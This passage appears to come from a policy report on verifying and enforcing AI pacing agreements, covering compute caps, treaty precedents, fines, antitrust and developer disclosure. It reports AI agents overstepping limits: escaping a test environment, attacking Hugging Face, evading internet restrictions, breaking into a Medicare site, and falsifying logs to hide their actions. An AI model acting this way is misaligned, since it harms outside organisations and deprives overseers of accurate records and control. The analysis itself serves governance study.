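The locks also face practical objections. A chip can count operations, but whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what someone does with the result. Older chips would have no locks, and each government would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving every chip two security processors, one made by each side, which would both have to agree before the chip could work. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch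 of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. That might be enough to prevent a large secret training run, but not the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised chip.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how slowly a government may respond to a breach it has already discovered. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. It was the first treaty between them to use extensive on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The inspections ended in 2001.

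Russia probably began to develop a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, when inspectors were no longer visiting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), American officials think the Russian military disguised the tests by first firing the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then firing it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on land. Each test could pass as legal, even though Russia was using them together to develop a banned weapon.

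| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By the mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development |
| 2008 | US officials notice suspicious activity |
| 2013 | The US government raises its concerns with Russia |
| July 2014 | It accuses Russia publicly |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The US government announces economic measures and research on a missile of its own |
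| 4 December 2018 | It gives Russia 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | Both governments suspend the treaty, and the United States gives six months' notice |
| 2 August 2019 | The United States leaves, and the treaty ends |

The Russian government denied the violation, claimed that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile launchers in Romania. The United States gave no evidence when it publicly accused Russia in 2014, so outsiders could not check the accusation at the time, but NATO later stated that all its members agreed that the missile violated the treaty.

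The US government first suspected a breach about eight years before Russia deployed the missile, and accused Russia more than two years before. That left time to respond, but the response came too late to stop the deployment. One reason may be that the breach seemed to matter little. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The United States could also keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and it knew that leaving the treaty would free Russia to build the new missiles without limit. When President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he also cited China's growing missile force, which the treaty did not cover.

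A government that feared a decisive AI breakout would presumably move faster. Even so, the 60-day warning and the six-month notice alone add up to about eight months, longer than the critical window of 6.89 months in Gan's example. The US government could suspend its obligations after the first 60 days, but even a two-month delay would bring Gan's date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. An AI pause would therefore need a clause that lets a party resume development as soon as inspectors confirm a breach. Such a clause would also make it easier for a government to start a race over a false alarm.

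## Companies and the governments that host them

The Russian state ordered the 9M729 missile, so the American government knew whom to hold responsible. Responsibility will often be less clear in AI, where governments sign the agreements but private companies train the systems.

### Four kinds of breach

Suppose that the American and Chinese governments have capped training compute, and that inspectors find an oversized training run. There are four possible explanations:

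| What happened | Who gains | Who can stop it | Whom the other parties would punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company cheated without its government's knowledge | The company and its investors | The host government, or staff who speak up | The company, through its host government |
| The government knew and looked away | The company and the government | Mainly the other parties | The government |
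| The government ordered the breach | The government, perhaps at the company's expense | The other parties | The government |
| The company moved the work abroad | The company and its new host | The new host, chip suppliers, and the old host through its export laws | The company and its new host, and the old host if it let the company go |

When a company cheats alone, its host government is the best enforcer, because it can search offices, seize records and jail executives. The Chinese government was the enforcer in the CFC-11 case. Punishing a government for a breach it knew nothing about could make it less willing to report the next one.

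Sometimes even the company does not know that a breach is happening. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agreement that punished only deliberate breaches would give developers too little reason to prevent accidents like this one.

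Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a government ignored a company's violation or was deceived about it, because in both cases they see an oversized training run and a government that claims to be surprised. Central and local officials may also have different interests. During China's campaign against smog between 2013 and 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials who rely on a local AI company for investment might similarly hide a data centre, and Beijing might not know about it.

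If the government ordered the breach, fining the company achieves little, because the government can reimburse it. A state can also use a supposedly civilian organisation to do forbidden work, as the Soviet Union did in its biological weapons programme.

A company that moves abroad may escape its old host's inspectors, but the old host may still have power over it. Without a clause like the MIRI draft's on citizens who work abroad, however, the old host could say that the work was no longer its concern. A company can easily move a few researchers abroad, but not 100,000 chips.

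### How large a fine should be

A developer that can choose whether to join has to prefer joining to staying out, and complying to cheating. Let V be what membership is worth to it, for instance through access to licensed chips and government contracts. Complying costs k. Cheating saves k and earns an extra g, after the cost of hiding it. A cheat pays a fine F with probability p, and an honest member pays it by mistake with probability q. The developer's payoffs are then:

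- staying out: 0
- joining and complying: V − k − qF
- joining and cheating: V + g − pF

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

F ≥ (k + g)/(p − q),

and joining honestly is at least as good as staying out when

F ≤ (V − k)/q.

The second condition caps the fine, because honest developers also risk having to pay it. If inspectors never made mistakes, the fine could be any size.

In an invented example, V is $3 billion, k is $2 billion and g is $3 billion. If a cheat has a 50% chance of being fined (p) and an honest developer has a 5% chance (q), any fine between $11.1 billion and $20 billion works. If q doubles to 10%, no fine works, because the fine must be at least $12.5 billion to deter cheating but no more than $10 billion to keep honest developers in. If p then rises to 70%, a fine between $8.3 billion and $10 billion works. With these values of V, k and g, a fine can work only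 if an honest developer is less than a sixth as likely as a cheat to be fined.

A host government can raise the upper limit by making developers worse off if they stay out. If non-members lose 2, the limit at a q of 10% rises from 10 to 30. Membership is also worth less to a developer if few of its rivals join, and if V falls below 2, the developer stays out however accurate the inspectors are.

Fines are a poor deterrent against breakout. If cheating could earn 100 instead of 3, the smallest fine that deterred it would be 227, even with a q of 5%. Few developers could pay that, and none would accept the risk of being fined that much by mistake. To prevent a breakout, somebody has to be able to stop the training run. Fines are better suited to late tests and missing reports.

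### Why a host government may enforce too little

These conditions assume that the host government wants to catch breaches by its own companies. But a breach that earns a company money may also give the country a lead over its rivals.

Suppose a government with Gan's payoffs discovers its company's secret training run. If it stops the run, it gets 2.5. If it says nothing, it takes the same gamble between 3.2 and 1.0 as a government that cheats, so a 32% chance of detection is again enough to make it stop the company.

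However, the government can claim it knew nothing. If the other party accepts this and only insists that the run stop, the government might lose just 0.15 from embarrassment and extra inspections. It then gets 2.35 when the other party finds out, and the required detection probability rises from 32% to 82%. The government has even more reason to ignore the run if the company can keep the model it trained.

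The other parties could hold governments responsible for everything their companies do, but that would punish honest governments for companies that deceived them. They could instead excuse a government that stops the training run within days, admits foreign inspectors and makes the company delete the model. Governments would then have good reason to report any breaches they find, though they might still prefer not to look for them.

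A government can also help its company cheat by cutting the inspectors' budget, without ordering a particular breach or knowing about it. In the earlier example with a q of 5%, a cut that lowers p from 50% to 20% raises the smallest fine that deters cheating from 11.1 to 33.3, well above what an honest developer would accept. Treaty inspectors who work alongside the national regulator, as they do in China's civil nuclear industry, would limit how far a government could weaken enforcement in this way.

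President Trump's remarks suggest that his government might be reluctant to restrain its own developers. Asked about calls to slow down, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Other parts of a country's government may act differently. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. California's residents bear part of any harm, while the state has less to gain than the federal government from military advantage over China.

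### What antitrust law allows

Developers could try to agree among themselves without their governments, but American competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies in restraint of trade. Courts normally condemn price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that a joint pause could count as an output restriction.

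He tests this on a proposal that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying it. The other developers then hear about the result and also stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead considers the legal risk of each:

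| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but lower if the tests are objective |
| Legal requirement | The law | None |

A voluntary pause is legally safe but easy for developers to abandon. A contract would make the promise firmer but also make the developers look more like a cartel. Only a legal requirement, which their government would have to impose, binds them without the antitrust risk.

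The law does allow restraint without an agreement. Courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as a violation, so each developer could pause for as long as it saw the others pausing. This can work in repeated-game theory, but the market experiments suggest that it is unlikely with four or more developers.

Developers would also struggle to get a reliable assurance that they wouldn't be sued. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, so an assurance from one agency would not bind the rest. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees purely as a limit on production. The firm considers it legally safer for developers to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable, but that would not stop a race.

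Some critics doubt that the developers need an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of much safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and any developer can pause alone or admit outside evaluators. Legal risk is a much stronger reason for not agreeing on a joint limit to the pace of development.

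### The pacing proposal of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow down without stopping. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that developers could lose control of their agents. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
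2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, which suggests he thought Anthropic would benefit on balance even if no rival followed. One benefit may be financial. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $2 trillion, and the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety. The second step is different because a developer that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead.

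For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up relatively little strategic advantage. In Gan's terms, this means a rival would gain less by breaking a speed limit than by breaking a complete pause. But a small breach of a speed limit may be harder to detect.

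Critics suspected that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's position. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the first step as a way of raising rivals' costs, since Amodei also wants governments to impose it on other companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would keep new companies out. It also quotes Amodei as preferring regulation because it reaches companies unwilling to cooperate. That is a sound answer to free-riding, whatever his motives. The critics have a stronger case about small developers, which could find it much harder to pay for evaluators.

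Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator's report that a developer had broken its word would deter the developer only if customers, investors or a government acted on it.

### From pledge to practice

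Altman called the evaluator plan a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since done different things:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like access for a METR team | Varies by evaluator and task |

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, will publish its risk assessments. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a financial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

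OpenAI's programme began as pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from the evaluator will spend four months at the company, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff Apollo's evaluators speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

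In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilots may satisfy the White House accord but do not meet Altman's pledge. He credits OpenAI for choosing credible evaluators when nobody forced it to. That seems fair, since OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research explain publicly what limits it worked under, which will at least let readers judge how much its findings are worth.

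OpenAI also dismissed three employees while it was negotiating these contracts. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

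### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing and security. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies against a rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights without saying how, but its rivals could not check this and so could not rely on its promise.

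At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 had published one by December 2025. Nine policies gave conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight gave conditions for halting development. xAI's and Amazon's policies covered deployment but not development, which left those companies freer to keep building. METR's count does not measure whether companies would actually stop if those conditions were met.

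Some policies also let companies adjust their requirements in response to rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed this if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and say publicly what it was doing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a risk that someone else had already created.

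These clauses protect a careful developer from being the only one to hold back. But if several developers have them, one careless release can allow all the others to lower their standards. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's conduct triggers its clause, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it does.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is what the payoff table predicts for a developer that fears being left behind, since only a developer far ahead can stop for a while and still be first. If the two leading developers both followed this rule and neither was far ahead, neither would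 pause, even if both thought their safeguards were inadequate.

### The pauses of 2026

Yet within months, both companies had paused some of their work:

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer |
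| OpenAI | Paused other training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September |
| OpenAI | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October |

These decisions show that developers will sometimes hold back without a treaty or a promise from their rivals. They probably did so mainly because the danger had begun to affect them directly. OpenAI's pauses followed breaches by its own agents, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A system that attacks other people's computers is a defective product that can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. In the earlier notation, b was greater than k, so stopping was the better choice whatever the others did.

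The pauses were also short. The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, whereas Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A leading developer loses little from a delay of a few weeks and can end it whenever it thinks the problem is solved. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would stop for a year while a rival caught up, especially if its own systems had caused no trouble.

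The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In September Altman had also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public, saying it would be unwise with so much happening in safety. This reduced one source of pressure to release new models quickly. But a developer can still use a model in-house after deciding not to sell it, including for AI research, where it could help the company pull ahead.

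## What developers know and others do not

Outsiders usually find out what a new model can do by using it, but they could not do this with GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI shelved its release. OpenAI still knows how the model scored on its tests, what went wrong in them and whether its researchers use the model in their own work, none of which satellites or chip records show.

### Hidden facts and hidden actions

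Economists divide private knowledge into hidden facts about a party, such as how far ahead it is, and hidden actions, such as training a model above the cap.

| What the developer knows | Kind | Why it matters to an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What its unreleased models can do | Fact | Others cannot tell how close it is to a breakout |
| How efficient its training methods are | Fact | A compute cap may restrict it less than others think |
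| How its models scored on safety tests | Fact | Others cannot tell whether it ought to stop |
| How it uses its models in-house | Action | It can speed up its research without releasing anything |
| Whether its systems have caused harm | Fact, until it hides an incident it has to report | Others cannot judge the danger or demand a remedy |

Private information can keep developers from signing an agreement in the first place. With Aarne and Petrie's payoffs, a developer with an 80% chance of winning a race expects 1.08 from racing, so it turns down an equal agreement worth 1. A developer with an even chance expects only 0.68 and would sign. Suppose the leader asks for better terms because it has a model that nobody else has seen. The others cannot check this, and a developer with an even chance would have good reason to make the same claim. Every developer will claim a lead if the others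 agree to better terms, but the real leader will stay out if they refuse.

A hidden fact can also undermine a deal that both sides were willing to sign. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard two discoveries behind accepts the leader's offer of shared technology, but a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race. If the laggard that is two behind secretly makes a discovery, it no longer wants the deal, and the leader has no way of knowing.

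Inspectors exist to detect hidden actions, but facts that only developers know make this harder. Suppose that 5% of developers under a compute cap cheat, and that cheating always produces a surprisingly good model. If 20% of honest developers also produce one because they have found a better training method, only about one in five of these models comes from a cheater. An honest developer could clear its name by showing inspectors its method, but that may be the secret it most wants to keep.

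### When knowing more makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which knowing more about the other participants can make a race more dangerous. It may therefore not be best for everyone to learn as much as possible about everyone else.

In the version with two developers, each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, M, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

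What the developers choose depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of M/(2e), or 1 if that is lower. Cutting corners by a small amount raises a developer's chance of winning by that amount divided by M, so it gains little when M is large.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by 1 + e, again up to 1. A strong developer can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway.
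- If both know both capabilities, only the leader's lead matters. When the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the laggard can win by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ. That gives it almost s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The leader therefore has to lower s to Δ/e before the laggard stops trying to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

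Averaging over all the capabilities that the developers might have, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (M) | Enmity (e) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the third row, developers who know only their own capability take risks when it is below 2, so the winner takes risks only if both capabilities are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. Developers who know both capabilities take risks when the two are within 1 of each other, which happens 44% of the time. In the last row, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because with less enmity, a developer that can see it is behind has less reason to take risks to get ahead.

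These results assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, the chance that the state with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead in score)).

With a lead of 0.1, that chance is 52% if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. In the main example, where capabilities range up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

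When states learn about a rival, they compete less if they find they are far apart in capability, but take fewer precautions to get ahead if they find they are close. When luck matters a lot, taking fewer precautions gains little even in a close race, so the reduction in competition is the stronger effect. When a tiny advantage settles the race, close rivals abandon their precautions. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but this is of little use as advice because developers cannot forget what they know.

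Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind, but they raced instead, and by 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite, which showed a small gap, also started a race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, and no race followed because rivals did not know how far behind they were. The cases were picked to fit the model, and none involved a disaster of the kind it describes. The missile race also shows that concealment can be dangerous, since with better information the Americans would have known they were ahead.

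The atomic bomb is a worrying precedent for AI, because if AI follows the same pattern, developers will be most secretive when the race is most decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results on fission. As the path to a bomb became clearer, American scientists began to conceal their work, and by 1944 the programme was consuming 0.4% of US national income. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

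### Knowing about capability and knowing about compliance

Neither model includes an agreement, but one is easy to add. Suppose two developers with an M of 2 and an enmity of 1 agree to take full precautions. If they know nothing about their capabilities, neither gains by cheating, since both would have taken full precautions anyway. Then both learn that one of them leads by 0.3. If the laggard complies, it loses and gets 0. If it secretly cuts its safety level to just below 0.7, it wins and gets almost 0.7.

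Knowing about capability therefore tempts the laggard to cheat by cutting its safety level. But if the leader sees the cut in time and lowers its own safety level to 0.3, the leader wins and the laggard still gets 0, so knowing about compliance removes the temptation. An agreement should therefore show that each developer is keeping the rule while revealing as little as possible about how close the race is, at least when a small lead could be decisive.

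Inspectors can confirm that a training run stayed below a compute cap without testing the model. A ban on releasing models with certain abilities is harder to verify, because inspectors must learn something about a model's capabilities to check compliance.

### Why silence is not always bad news

One might expect developers with good safety records to disclose them even without a rule requiring it. Suppose that a developer's safety record is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, with each value equally likely, and that customers pay what they think it is worth. If every developer is silent, customers assume the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 disclose their records. Customers then know that a silent developer has at most a 3, and assume 2, so the developer with a 3 discloses as well. The developer with a 2 then does the same for the same reason. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and customers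 can infer its record from its silence.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could choose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average, which suggests that senders kept quiet because they expected to get away with it. Regulators and investors may wait years to learn what a developer withheld, so they get little of the feedback that made receivers more sceptical.

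The argument also fails if disclosure hurts the developer. Suppose that publishing the evidence lowers a developer's payoff by 1.2, perhaps because it reveals useful techniques to rivals. Developers with a 5 or a 4 still disclose, but once they have, a developer with a 3 gets 1.8 by disclosing and 2 by staying silent. Developers with a 3 therefore stay silent along with those with a 1 or a 2, even though they are fairly safe. And if outsiders cannot check the evidence, a developer with a 1 can claim a 5, so outsiders learn nothing from disclosure.

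It is also often unclear whether a result is good news for a developer. A model's skill at finding software flaws may attract customers, but it may also alarm a regulator and prompt a rival to work faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states may hide a breakthrough because showing that something is possible can draw in more competitors. They add that states may also display their strength to deter rivals, as with the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. A developer's silence could therefore mean that it is hiding a failing or protecting an advance that others might steal.

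### Inspections that reveal too much

If developers do not volunteer enough information, governments can insist on inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the lack of arms control agreements, because a state can always let inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn things that help their own government attack or outcompete the inspected state.

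In one model, one state may arm in secret and the other monitors it. A deal requires inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than is safe, no deal is possible.

With Gan's payoffs, deterrence needs a detection probability of at least 32%. The monitoring state gets 2.5 from the agreement and 1.0 from abandoning it to race. Suppose its inspectors also learn secrets, so that every ten percentage points of detection add 0.3 to its payoff from racing. Racing then becomes as attractive as the agreement at a detection probability of 50%, so a level between 32% and 50% deters defection while the monitoring state still prefers the agreement. If the secrets add 0.5 instead, that upper limit falls to 30%, which is too low for deterrence, so no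 level meets both conditions.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections did not have this side effect, however strong the temptation to cheat. That conclusion is probably too strong for AI, because it assumes that states can make monitoring as good as they like and that a violation caught at once leaves nobody worse off than if there had been no deal. A state that had stopped its research under a pause would be further behind when it responded to a violation than it would have been without the deal.

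The two requirements conflicted in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Iraqi government hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. American intelligence agencies knew how good Iraq was at concealment, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and they wrongly took the obstruction as a sign that the programmes continued. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the inspections because it feared that the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam.

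The same trade-off helps explain which weapons states managed to limit. Between the world wars, governments could use espionage to monitor the construction of large warships, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in American and Soviet negotiations during the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases (Iraq, the powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

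How bad the trade-off is depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making weapons from it. Inspectors can check the first at a few large plants, but the second might take them into many military bases. A limit on AI chips or electricity is more like the first ban, and a limit on research methods is more like the second. An AI data centre may hold a developer's model weights, its training methods and its customers' data. Harack and colleagues also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, which would make inspectors even less welcome. A government could reduce the problem by keeping secret military work out of the data centres it opens to inspectors, but it would then have to show that nothing forbidden was happening in the closed ones.

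### Who knew about the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November:

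| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check |
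| 14 September | They begin to confirm that the flaw is real |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for nearly eight weeks. OpenAI then knew for four weeks before it told anyone in the Australian government, which took another nine days to inform its own leaders and AI experts. A strict rule on reporting known incidents would have shortened only OpenAI's four-week delay. The company attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts was reasonable, but OpenAI could have privately warned the agency in the meantime.

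On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting other organisations go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. There is a good argument for this, since announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. But it also means the public may be the last to hear about incidents that hurt outsiders.

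Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, according to the company's technical report. VOA, citing Reuters, adds that the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. This is a problem for any inspector who relies on a developer's records, because even an honest developer could unknowingly hand over false ones.

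### What governments are entitled to know

No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026). Some states have their own reporting laws, but bills that would create a federal duty have stalled in Congress. The White House accord does not require companies to report safety problems to a regulator or set deadlines for reporting. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it cannot make them binding.

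The US government also has limited means of finding out for itself. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. By one count, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

Chinese regulators have more formal power. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that they can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and can require some security assessments before launch. But these rules depend on a company providing a public service, so a model that a developer kept for its own research would seem to escape most of them. China's newest safety framework recommends that developers check safety during training, and lists models that deceive evaluators or escape from tests as risks, but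 it is only guidance.

Legal authority is also of limited use without expertise. Lee and Hedlin report that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, that some lack technical skill, and that many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. Neither government can share what it does not know, so the incident channel between Washington and Beijing may carry little information.

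### Who should learn what

The main remedies differ in what they reveal and to whom:

| Remedy | What it reveals | Who learns it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Capabilities, test results and conduct inside the company | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish | Work that the company keeps from them |
| Incident reporting | Events that the developer has noticed | A regulator or the victim, and perhaps other governments | Unnoticed incidents, and dangerous abilities that have not yet caused one |
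| Protected whistleblowing | Deliberate breaches and cover-ups | An inspector, a regulator or the press | Secrets that very few people share |
| Privacy-preserving computation | The answer to an agreed question | The parties to the agreement | Anything that the developer does not submit |

Evaluators like those that Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit can learn about models before release, the stage at which Chinese and American rules are weakest. They could also report that a developer had kept a rule without revealing how capable its models were. But they would have to be independent enough for rivals to believe them. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American evaluator paid by an American developer, and the US government is very unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator work inside OpenAI.

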